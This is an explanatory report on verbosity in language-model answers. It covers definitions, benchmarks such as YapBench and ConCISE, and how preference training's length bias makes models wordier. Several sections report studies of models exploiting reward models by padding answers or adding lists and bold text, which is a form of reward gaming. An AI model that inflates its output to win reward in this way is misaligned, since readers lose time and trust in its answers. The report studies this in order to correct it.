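# Verbosity in language-model output and its cost to readers

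## What verbosity is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Verbosity in a language model's output is text beyond what the reader needs for their purpose. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to draft emails, reports, code and court filings, which other people then have to read.

OpenAI (2025) gives a simple example in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. A user asks for the capital of France. One reply is "Paris is the capital of France." The other says that France is in Western Europe, describes its history, cuisine, art and architecture, and mentions only in its third sentence that Paris is the capital. OpenAI approves the first reply and marks the second as a violation.

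### Length, verbosity and density

Length is the number of words, characters or other units in a text. The short reply has 6 words and the padded one has 35, but length alone doesn't show whether 35 words were too many.

Verbosity measures the word count against what the reader needs. For someone who wanted the name of a city, about 29 of the 35 words are unnecessary, and the reader has to get through 23 words before reaching "Paris".

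Density is how much information each word carries. A reply can be verbose without being low in density, as the French example shows. The padded reply contains perhaps eight facts in 35 words and the short one contains one fact in six, so by this rough count the padded reply is slightly denser. It is verbose because the user asked for only one of the eight facts.

Text can also be too dense. Suppose an engineer leaves a note reading "Stale 401s: cache TTL exceeds session expiry; invalidate on refresh." None of its ten words is unnecessary, and a colleague who works on the same system understands it immediately. A manager first has to find out that a 401 is the error a website returns when a login is missing or out of date, that a cache is a store of saved copies, and that TTL is the time a copy stays there, and then work out how these things together cause the error. The manager could understand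 a version of about thirty words in one reading: "Some users see login errors because the site keeps a saved copy of their login after it has expired. Deleting the copy at each new login fixes the problem."

Some faults of prose fall outside all three terms. In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a thread on the forum of the Julia programming language, one participant criticised machine-written prose. Another had a model summarise the criticism in one sentence, roughly that such prose is both dense and meandering, and asked whether anything had been lost. The critic answered that the summary missed the point, which was that machine prose is badly organised, giving too much weight to details and too little to central ideas. Bad organisation makes text of any length harder to read, and a word count does not measure it.

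The minimal sufficient answer is a benchmark for the right amount of text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. As a working rule, removing any part of it should damage correctness or clarity. The minimal sufficient answer is the author's name when a user asks who wrote *1984*, and a short question back when the user's whole message is "help". Because the answer must be clear, the engineer's note does not qualify as an answer to the manager.

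### Why verbosity depends on the reader and the purpose

The phrase "typical user" works well for questions about capitals and authors, where nearly everyone needs the same thing, but less well for explanations. An explanation of encrypted messaging might begin with a paragraph on what a key is. A beginner can't follow the rest without that paragraph, but it is padding for a security engineer, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is verbose.

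Lambert's (2026) lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, give two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. In the first, the Apollo program culminates in a lunar landing in 1969 and astronauts descend to collect samples. In the second, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around and come home safely. The explanations are nearly the same length, at 28 and 26 words, but only the second is much use to the child. An adult who wanted the year and the program's name would need the first.

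Purpose can change the answer even when the reader stays the same. OpenAI's document has several cases that pull against the French one:

- Asked how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, a model that replies "about 100" and stops has done badly, in OpenAI's judgement. The figure is an estimate, and the user needs the assumptions behind it to know what it is worth.
- Asked to explain the causes of the First World War in detail, a model that gives a four-sentence summary has ignored the request.
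- Asked to list every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024, a model should produce the whole list, which comes to 23 lines. The result is long and not verbose at all.
- Asked a follow-up question about a piece of software, a model should leave out the installation steps that it gave in its previous reply. The steps were necessary the first time, and the user now has them.

OpenAI says it wants models to give thorough answers and finished work that users can use immediately, but also to avoid uninformative or redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money. No fixed word count could meet both demands for every request.

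Length is hard to separate from need, even for people who try. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling (2026)* contains a rating prompt that defines verbosity as how much text a response uses relative to the need, on a scale from 0 to 4. But the descriptions of the ratings rely heavily on length: a 1 is "a few sentences at most", a 2 is of "moderate length", and a 4 is very long and full of redundancy. An answer that is long only because it has to be doesn't clearly fit any of these ratings.

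### How a model writes, and how it stops

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The vocabulary also contains a stop token, an invisible marker that means the text ends here. *Large Language Models (2026)*, a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes the response as essentially complete once the model generates this token. Otherwise, an answer ends only when an external limit cuts it off, wherever it happens to be.

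In the earlier example about France, once the model has written "Paris is the capital of France.", the next token could be the stop token or any token that begins another sentence. If training has made stopping the most likely continuation at that point, the answer will usually end there. If training has favoured answers that go on to mention the Eiffel Tower, the model will probably write another sentence, and the same alternatives will arise when that sentence ends. The length of the answer is the number of steps before the model produces the stop token. Length is learned behaviour, like replying in French to a question written in French, and the model has no separate setting for the number of words.

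Stopping sooner is therefore different from writing concisely. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, point out that a model cannot skip a redundant passage and resume as though it had never produced it. At each step it either continues or ends. In one of their illustrations, a user wants five examples, and artificially boosting the stop token ends the reply in the middle of the third. To give all five concisely, the model would have had to start writing differently much earlier.

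A model has some advance information about how long its answer will be, even though it makes no separate decision about length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal state. The probe could estimate an answer's total length before the model had produced any tokens, though with considerable error, and estimates made during the answer were often more accurate. *LARFT* (2026) also describes a running count of length in the internal state, and *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the length of outputs by scaling particular units inside the network. So something like a rough expectation of length forms in the same network that produces the words, and training can shape it along with everything else.

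A diffusion model starts from rough guesses for a whole block of positions and refines them over several passes, instead of writing token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* describes one such model answering a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one pass, the model had marked every position beyond the 55th as empty, although many of the words were still undecided. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

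### The stages of training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text from the web, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world, but teaches it little about when a question has been answered. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a model fresh from pretraining continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

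Post-training turns this text-predictor into an assistant. In the same book, a post-trained model answers in two sentences. The first says that Bush was the president, and the second adds that he served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009. Lambert calls this answer concise, and it is compared with the earlier ramble, but the second sentence goes beyond what the question asked. Post-training consists mainly of three kinds of training.

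Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or by other models. The examples include where each answer ends, so the model also learns how long answers in the collection usually are.

**Preference training.** People, or models standing in for them, see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, written r. The scores translate into predicted choices by a standard formula:

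P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives answer A about a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Another term in the calculation keeps the assistant close to its starting point, so that it doesn't learn to produce nonsense that scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

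Each score applies to the whole answer, so a useless paragraph isn't scored separately. Each recorded choice shows which answer was preferred, but not why. If longer answers are preferred somewhat more often, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for being long. Researchers call this length bias.

**Verifiable-reward training**, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against tests. Correct results are rewarded directly, without a reward model. In its plain form, RLVR checks only correctness, so the readability of the text around the answer does not affect the reward.

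These are kinds of training, and their order can vary. Lambert traces the change from the three-step recipe of 2022 (imitation, reward model, reinforcement learning) to recipes that repeat and mix the stages. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then teaching a single final model to match them. The makers of the leading assistants do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders can seldom say with confidence which stage made a particular assistant long-winded.

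### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

Many current models write at length before they answer, trying approaches, checking steps and going back over mistakes. This text is called hidden reasoning, or a hidden chain of thought, because the product usually hides it from the user or shows only a summary. It consists of tokens like any other output, so it costs money and the user has to wait for it, but nobody has to read it.

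Hidden reasoning can partly replace working shown in the visible answer, which is the part a person reads. OpenAI prefers a direct answer followed by any explanation, but makes an exception for hard problems when a model has no hidden reasoning. The model may then write out its working in the answer, because avoiding errors matters more than directness. Some long answers from older assistants had this excuse. It is weaker for models with hidden reasoning, which can work through a problem at length and still give a one-line answer.

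This report covers visible answers and the documents people make from them, but not hidden reasoning. Borisov and colleagues also leave hidden reasoning out of their counts wherever a provider reports it separately. The boundary depends on who reads the text. If a user copies a model's working into a report for a colleague, the working counts too, because the colleague has to deal with it like any other text.

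### Senders, recipients and reviewers

Someone who asks an assistant a question and is the only reader of the reply can skim, stop, or ask for a shorter version. When the text is passed on, the person who requested it is no longer the only one who has to read it. The sender is the person who has a model produce a text and passes it on, and the recipient is the person who has to read, check or act on it. A reviewer is a recipient with a duty to judge the text before others rely on it, such as a programmer who approves changes to shared code, a referee for a scientific journal or, in effect, a judge ruling on a filing. *Producing high quality work in the era of GenAI (2026)*, a blog post, observes that people can put down a novel when it gets dull but often can't do the same with what they read at work. Reviewers have the least freedom to skip, because the passage they skip may contain an error.

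A sender can now have a model produce twenty pages in a minute or two, with hardly more effort than two paragraphs would take. Each recipient still reads at human speed, so the total reading time grows with the number of recipients.

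## How excess length is measured

Measuring excess length means comparing a text's word count with an estimate of how many words the reader needed. Published measures of verbosity differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

Token-use figures are based on simple counts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, calculates the average number of tokens a model produces per task in its tests. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its index of coding work. Token use matters to whoever pays for it, but the count can include hidden reasoning and code that nobody reads, and it doesn't account for how many tokens each task needed.

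### YapBench

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, gets its estimate from people. It consists of 304 English prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough, each with a minimal sufficient answer as its baseline. The prompts fall into three groups:

- 60 unclear inputs, such as "fix this", a row of punctuation marks or the bare number 42. The baseline is a short request for clarification, or an acknowledgement such as "OK."
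- 126 questions about single facts. The baseline is a word, a number or a short phrase.
- 118 requests for one line of code or a single command. The baseline is that line and nothing else.

When reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest good answer to a prompt, Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped the prompt. They then sent every prompt to every model separately, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company normally puts before a user's message).

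The score for one prompt is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

score = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the model's reply and B is the length of the baseline. A reply shorter than the baseline scores zero, so curt replies can't offset long ones. The formula measures length in characters rather than tokens because models divide text into tokens differently. It subtracts the baseline length instead of dividing by it because some baselines are a single character long, and dividing by one would give any ordinary sentence a very high score.

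In one factual prompt, the model must name the largest planet in our solar system. The baseline is "Jupiter", so B is 7. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied with that one word and scored max(0, 7 − 7) = 0. Gemini 3 Pro began with "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." That sentence has 50 characters and would have scored 43 by itself. The reply also gave the planet's mass, its diameter in miles and kilometres, and the number of Earths that would fit inside, which brought its length to about 290 characters and its score to about 280.

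A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of three medians, one for each group. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order. GPT-3.5 Turbo has medians of 18, 36 and 14, so its index is (18 + 36 + 14) / 3 = 22.7. Using medians stops a few very long replies from dominating the result, but it also means that a model that is usually brief and writes a full page one time in ten can score as well as one that is always brief.

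### Scores for 76 models

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 22.7 is the best score of the 76 models, and the worst is 1,427, for GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Half of the models score above about 274. The count of 76 treats some models as two entries, one with hidden reasoning switched on and one with it off. These seven show how much the groups differ:

| Model | Unclear input | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
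|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

A model's rank depends on the mix of requests. GPT-5 has the best score on single facts but ranks 14th overall because it typically answers an unclear message with 272.5 characters more than necessary. Grok 4.1 Fast is brief with unclear messages and code but long-winded about facts. GPT-4 Turbo adds little to a fact but typically surrounds a one-line command with 616 characters of other text. The overall ranking weights the groups of requests equally, which is a choice. GPT-5 would rank first for someone who asked only factual questions.

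Hidden reasoning did not consistently lengthen or shorten the visible answers. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2's index fell from 426 to 215, while Qwen Plus's rose from 267 to 800.

Small differences in the index matter little to readers. "Paris is the capital of France." would score 26 against a baseline of "Paris", although OpenAI's guidelines present that sentence as the right reply. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 is 64 characters, or about eleven words. GLM-4.5's typical excess is more than 200 words, which is a burden for someone who wanted one line.

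Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for 57 models and found a weak upward trend (r = 0.21). Release date accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence that newer models are wordier is therefore weak, but there is also no sign that models became briefer as they became more capable.

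All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Borisov and colleagues maintain a live leaderboard for newer releases, but their published results don't include 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Other ratings cover 2026 models but measure something different. The data company Snorkel AI scores the verbosity of program code on long programming tasks, where GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting gets 0.158 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol gets 0.376. These scores may not carry over to prose. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* covers "use of filler and generic language" among other traits, and combines the traits into indexes that rank models. A rank can show which model pads more, but not how much of its text is unnecessary.

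YapBench counts the characters in an answer but doesn't check whether the answer is right. "Saturn" would get a perfect score of zero on the question about the smallest planet because it has only six letters. Borisov and colleagues consider their questions too easy for this to matter, which is probably fair for the short answer but not for the padding around it. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger in diameter. The score doesn't reflect the effort a reader needs to notice the contradiction and work out which statement to believe.

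The baselines are also partly a matter of judgement. Borisov and colleagues give the baseline for the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. Two characters make no difference there, but two competent people asked for the shortest adequate summary of a contract could easily write summaries that differ by several hundred words. Dropping the prompts that reviewers disagreed about makes the scores more reliable but removes the hard cases, leaving short questions with short, agreed answers. The benchmark doesn't cover reports, emails and other long documents, where excess text probably wastes the most reading time.

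### Measuring without a reference answer

People can write 304 baselines by hand, but not one for every answer that a company's assistant gives. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, get round this by having a language model shorten the answer in three ways. It summarises the answer in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word that the meaning can spare. A model then checks whether each version keeps the original meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score is the average length of the three versions as a share of the original:

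ConCISE = (S + E + P) / (3 × A)

A is the number of words in the answer, and S, E and P are the numbers of words in the summary, the extracted sentences and the pruned text. A 100-word answer whose three shortened versions have 40, 50 and 60 words scores 0.5, and an answer that the model can't shorten scores 1. Ghafari and colleagues describe the terms as differences in length, but the score would then fall as answers became more concise, whereas their score rises. The published formula has no term for the result of the check, so it is unclear what happens to a version that fails.

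The test of ConCISE used answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, which GPT-4o had padded with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people rated how concise the answers were. ConCISE's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings when GPT-4o did the shortening, and 0.47 when Mistral Large 2 did it. When a GPT model simply rated each answer from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from none.

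ConCISE also matched human judgments of which of two answers was more concise in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. When asked the same question directly, a GPT model matched them in 39 per cent, which is worse than chance. But GPT-4o was instructed to make the padded answers notably longer, so always picking the shorter answer might have done as well as ConCISE. Ghafari and colleagues don't report that comparison.

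A more basic problem is that ConCISE compares an answer only with shortened versions of itself. Gemini's reply about Jupiter has about 53 words. A version that keeps every fact in note form might have 19, or 36 per cent of the original. The user needed only the word "Jupiter", which is 2 per cent of the original, but that version would fail the check because it omits the other facts. ConCISE can therefore find repetition and wordy phrasing, but it largely misses true, unrepeated facts that the user didn't ask for.

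It can also reward text that is too dense. The engineer's ten-word note about login errors, for example, would score close to 1. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, point out that a model shortening a text may classify necessary material as redundant, such as disclosures that financial regulators require or explanations in teaching.

*StrategyBench* (2026) has a narrower measure for written strategies. It compares each sentence with every other sentence and subtracts the average similarity from 1. The formula detects only repetition, and it gives a one-sentence text the maximum score however long the sentence is.

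### Reading time and the reader's task

YapBench and ConCISE give an extra word the same weight wherever it appears in a response. Position matters a great deal to readers, though, because someone who finds the answer in the first line can often ignore the rest.

Research on web search dealt with this before chatbots were common. In 2012 Sakai and Kato, in *One Click One Revisited*, studied a contest in which systems had to answer a query with one short text that would fit on a phone. People first listed the pieces of information that a good answer should contain, with the shortest string of characters that would convey each one. One measure, S, gives a piece of information less credit the further into the text it appears, and no credit after L characters. The organisers set L at 500, roughly what a Japanese reader gets through in a minute. Another measure, T, divides the length of the shortest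 strings by the length of the whole text. When only one piece of information matters, the formulas reduce to:

S = (L − position in the answer) / (L − position in an ideal answer)

T = length of the shortest string / length of the answer

In Gemini's reply, the word "Jupiter" ends at character 49. With L still set at 500 for illustration, S = (500 − 49) / (500 − 7) = 0.91, and T = 7 / 290 = 0.02. The user gets the fact almost immediately, and nearly all the rest of the reply is surplus. Sakai and Kato found the same pattern in two answers about the three duties of a Japanese citizen. Their S scores were nearly equal, at 0.977 and 0.988, while their T scores were 0.014 and 0.400.

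The result depends on how patient the reader is assumed to be. When Sakai and Kato cut L, the patience setting, from 500 characters to 250, the ranking of some systems changed, because one team's systems covered more of the important information and another's put the most important items first. Both measures need people to list the information and find it in each answer, and S assumes that everyone reads at a constant speed.

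Reading speed varies widely with the task. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports a formula that Smucker and Clarke fitted to the time people took to judge whether search results were relevant: 7.8 seconds per document plus 0.018 seconds per word. People reading at that rate per word are skimming. Reading the whole text takes about 0.23 seconds per word, according to recent estimates for news articles. At those speeds, a thousand surplus words would take a skimmer 18 seconds and a full reader nearly four minutes.

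*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* by Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compares word count with predicted reading time. The researchers trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long readers look at each word, then told GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles and keep all the facts. The rewrites had 2.7 per cent fewer words on average, but predicted reading time fell by only 1.2 per cent, from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds, because the predicted time per word rose. It tended to rise more in articles that GPT-5.6 Terra shortened more.

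The study used a model to predict reading times and had nobody read the articles. The difference in time per word was 3.5 milliseconds, while the model's typical error on new texts was about 15 milliseconds. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias in how the model handles machine-written prose. The model was trained on newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedia entries. *EMTeC* (2024), a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading machine-generated text, could in principle provide a direct check. It includes the time readers spent going back over earlier words.

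Character counts and reading time don't measure whether the reader understood. *Readability Research* (2021) points out that a reader who misses some information must either do without it or read again. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) assessed understanding from what students wrote after an AI tutor's reply. Each extra 100 words in the reply was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds that the student showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with higher understanding, even after allowing for length. The study can't show that length was the cause, since students with harder problems may have received longer replies.

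*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether readers succeed at their task. A "reader model" stands in for the person who requested the work. It has the request, the person's field and their files, but no record of how the agent did the work. A reply fails if it leaves out information the reader needs, is in the wrong language, or has no sentence that answers the request. The reader model's verdict matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 82 per cent of 300 replies. The annotators' median reading time was 85 seconds for replies that most of them failed and 50 seconds for replies that most of them passed.

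The test detects missing information, so a reply that contains everything the person needs can pass even with three extra pages. Measuring the excess would require comparing reading times among the replies that pass. The excess would be the time a reader spends on a reply minus the time they would spend on the quickest version that still let them do the task. No established benchmark seems to measure this. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), an experiment on how answer length affects people's ability to spot errors, could not separate length from reading time and recommends that future studies measure reading time directly.

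## How training on human preferences rewards longer answers

If raters slightly prefer longer answers, preference training can give a model a strong tendency to write them. The bias can grow when the reward model learns from the raters' choices, and again when the assistant is trained to get higher scores from the reward model.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model has to learn a gap between the two scores that reproduces this rate in the formula given earlier:

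0.6 = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), so gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A longer answer now scores 0.41 points more than an equally good shorter one, so the assistant can raise its score by writing more. This increase can outweigh a difference in quality. If raters would pick the better of two equally long answers 55 per cent of the time, the better answer scores higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Lengthening the worse answer adds 0.41 to its score, which makes it the higher-scoring answer.

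Reinforcement learning then enlarges the bias. How much depends on β, a number that sets how firmly training holds the assistant near its starting point. A perfect balance between that hold and the pull of the score would multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the assistant starts out equally likely to write the long answer and the short one, the odds in favour of the long one become e^(0.41/β):

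| β | Chance of the long answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With β at 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. Researchers often set β at 0.1 or lower, which makes the assistant write the long answer almost every time, even though the raters were close to indifferent. Real training only approximates this balance, and a real model can produce answers of many lengths, not just two. Training still favours whichever answer scores higher, so a small difference in score can determine which answer the model gives nearly every time.

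In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of pairs in three collections of preference data. The answers in those pairs differed in quality, so better content may explain part of the preference for longer ones.

### A reward for length alone

Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during preference training, but mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement it accounted for. They trained versions of Llama, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), in three settings:

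- General questions, with 19,600 pairs of answers and human raters.
- Technical questions from the website Stack Exchange, with 100,000 pairs and users' upvotes in place of raters.
- Conversations, with 40,000 pairs in which a model had written a good answer and a deliberately worse one.

The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical ones and from 59 to 94 in conversations. The reward rose too. To measure how much of that rise came from something other than length, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. The share of the gain that remained was 2 per cent on general questions, 27 per cent in conversations and 53 per cent on technical questions, perhaps because the technical answers were already near the length limit.

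The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target for general questions was 156 tokens. An answer of that length scored 1 and one of 78 tokens scored 0.5, whether or not it was correct. Simulated raters built from OpenAI's models then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

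| What produced the answers | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the reward model in all three settings. The simulated raters' preference for long answers does not seem to fully explain this. On general questions (bottom row), the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length.

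Singhal and colleagues suspect that the term holding the model near its starting point was responsible. Repetitive filler would have taken the model far from how it used to write, so it had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the term, the win rates fell to 53, 58 and 51 per cent. The experiment shows that the assistant learned little from these reward models that it could not have learned from a word count, though it doesn't show that length is all people want.

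The researchers also looked into why the reward models depended so heavily on length. Length was an easy pattern to learn from data in which quality was hard to see. For most pairs, the models gave the two answers nearly the same score. The pairs they separated confidently tended to be ones where the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. On general questions, the longer answer had won only 55.7 per cent of the time in the data, yet the correlation between length and score reached 0.72.

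### Why direct preference optimisation has the same problem

In direct preference optimisation, the assistant's own probabilities take the place of the reward model. The method treats this quantity as an answer's reward:

r = β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

Training changes the new probabilities until the gaps in r fit the raters' choices. If two answers are equally good and raters prefer the longer one 60–40, the gap must again be 0.41. The odds in favour of the longer answer therefore rise by a factor of e^(0.41/β), or about 58 when β is 0.1. Training with a reward model gives the same result, so leaving the reward model out doesn't remove the bias.

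Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on two sets of human choices. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a set of conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries. Despite these small differences, the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than was normal in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers, as the formula predicts.

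The training method may also add a bias of its own. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that direct preference optimization is sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the raters' choices, and its corrected procedure shortened outputs by 10 to 40 per cent while improving performance.

Park and colleagues tried a simpler method, deducting a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Training then adjusts the model less when the longer answer won, because length already explains part of the choice, and more when the shorter answer won. The resulting models wrote answers much closer in length to the starting model's, and their win rates barely changed. They also won clearly more often than models whose answers stayed equally short because of a large β.

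### The shape of the bias, and the part formatting plays

Deducting a fixed amount per token assumes that every extra token inflates the reward equally. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, checked this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens and more slowly between 100 and 200, with no clear pattern beyond that. This suggests that padding raises the score most in short answers, where a model might turn one sentence into a paragraph. But the data came from the same collection of short conversations that Park and colleagues used, so the lack of a pattern beyond 200 tokens may only reflect a shortage of longer examples.

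Reward models can also learn to favour surface features other than length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, such as a list or bold text. A reward model trained on about 72,000 pairs without any lists scored the version with a list higher 51 per cent of the time, which is close to neutral. They then added about 500 pairs, or 0.7 per cent of the data, in which the answer with a list always won, and the model scored the version with a list higher 77.5 per cent of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the bold version's win rate from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

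Assistants trained against the biased reward models used more lists and bold text, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer. The effect was stronger when the reward model scored new answers during training. One round of this training, with 20,000 requests, produced about as much bias as training on 60,000 requests whose answers were scored in advance.

People also seem to favour longer answers and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 does. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39 per cent of the preferred answers and 32 per cent of the rejected ones. We can't tell from these figures alone whether voters liked the lists themselves or the kind of answer that tends to contain them.

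### Corrections and what they cost

The most obvious correction is to drop pairs from the data until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues found that this worked well on technical questions, where it cut the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and the shorter answers beat the ordinary model's 57 per cent of the time. On general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which is close to guessing. In conversations, the reward model remained strongly biased towards longer answers. A direct length penalty did no better, and training with it failed to converge in two of the three settings.

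Later researchers have mostly tried to correct the length bias by separating length from quality in the reward model or its data. In an early example, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained one part of the reward model to learn the length bias so that another part could learn what people wanted.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead corrected the scores of a finished reward model. They fitted a curve to the average score at each length and subtracted it, so each answer was judged against others of similar length. Suppose answers of about 2,000 characters average 3.0 points and answers of about 1,000 characters average 2.5. After the correction, a long answer with 3.1 points scores 0.1, and a short one with 2.8 scores 0.3 and ranks higher. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one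 processor. Across 33 reward models, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average, and the few models that got worse lost about one point at most.

The method assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones. If they are better, it removes some credit for real quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues provide a setting that removes only part of the length effect, but someone still has to decide how much of that effect reflects better answers.

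Zhao and colleagues used their fitted curve differently, retraining the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the curve. The original reward model agreed with people 80 per cent of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 59 per cent when they had chosen the shorter one. After retraining, these figures were 71 and 67 per cent. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8 to 69.0 per cent, because people had chosen the longer answer more often in the test data and a bias towards length had therefore improved accuracy.

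Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, corrected the data with counterfactual pairs, which change one property of an answer while keeping another fixed. They had a model make answers longer or shorter without changing their meaning, and make answers worse without changing their length. If a reward model reversed its choice when only the length had changed, they added a pair with the choice corrected. They generated about 945,000 comparisons for 50,000 original pairs.

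The corrected reward model no longer favoured longer answers, but it is less clear that it had learned to recognise better ones. On Chatbot Arena votes where people had chosen a much shorter answer, the original reward model matched their choice 25 per cent of the time and the corrected one 49 per cent, where random choice would give 50 per cent. On a broader test of reward models, average accuracy rose only from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72 to 49 per cent. The assistant trained with the corrected reward model still did much better than one trained with the original, so the improvement may have come mainly from removing the reward for length.

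A different approach is to let the reward for length depend on the request. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject often wants a fuller answer than someone with a specific factual question. Their reward model gives separate scores for quality and length and combines them:

reward = quality score + weight for this request × length score

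Another part of the model sets the weight based on the request. This reward model matched people's choices 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for an ordinary reward model and about 58 to 59 per cent for two corrections that treated all requests alike. Its error rate was lower than the ordinary model's when raters had chosen the shorter answer (47 per cent instead of 64) but higher when they had chosen the longer one (30 per cent instead of 19).

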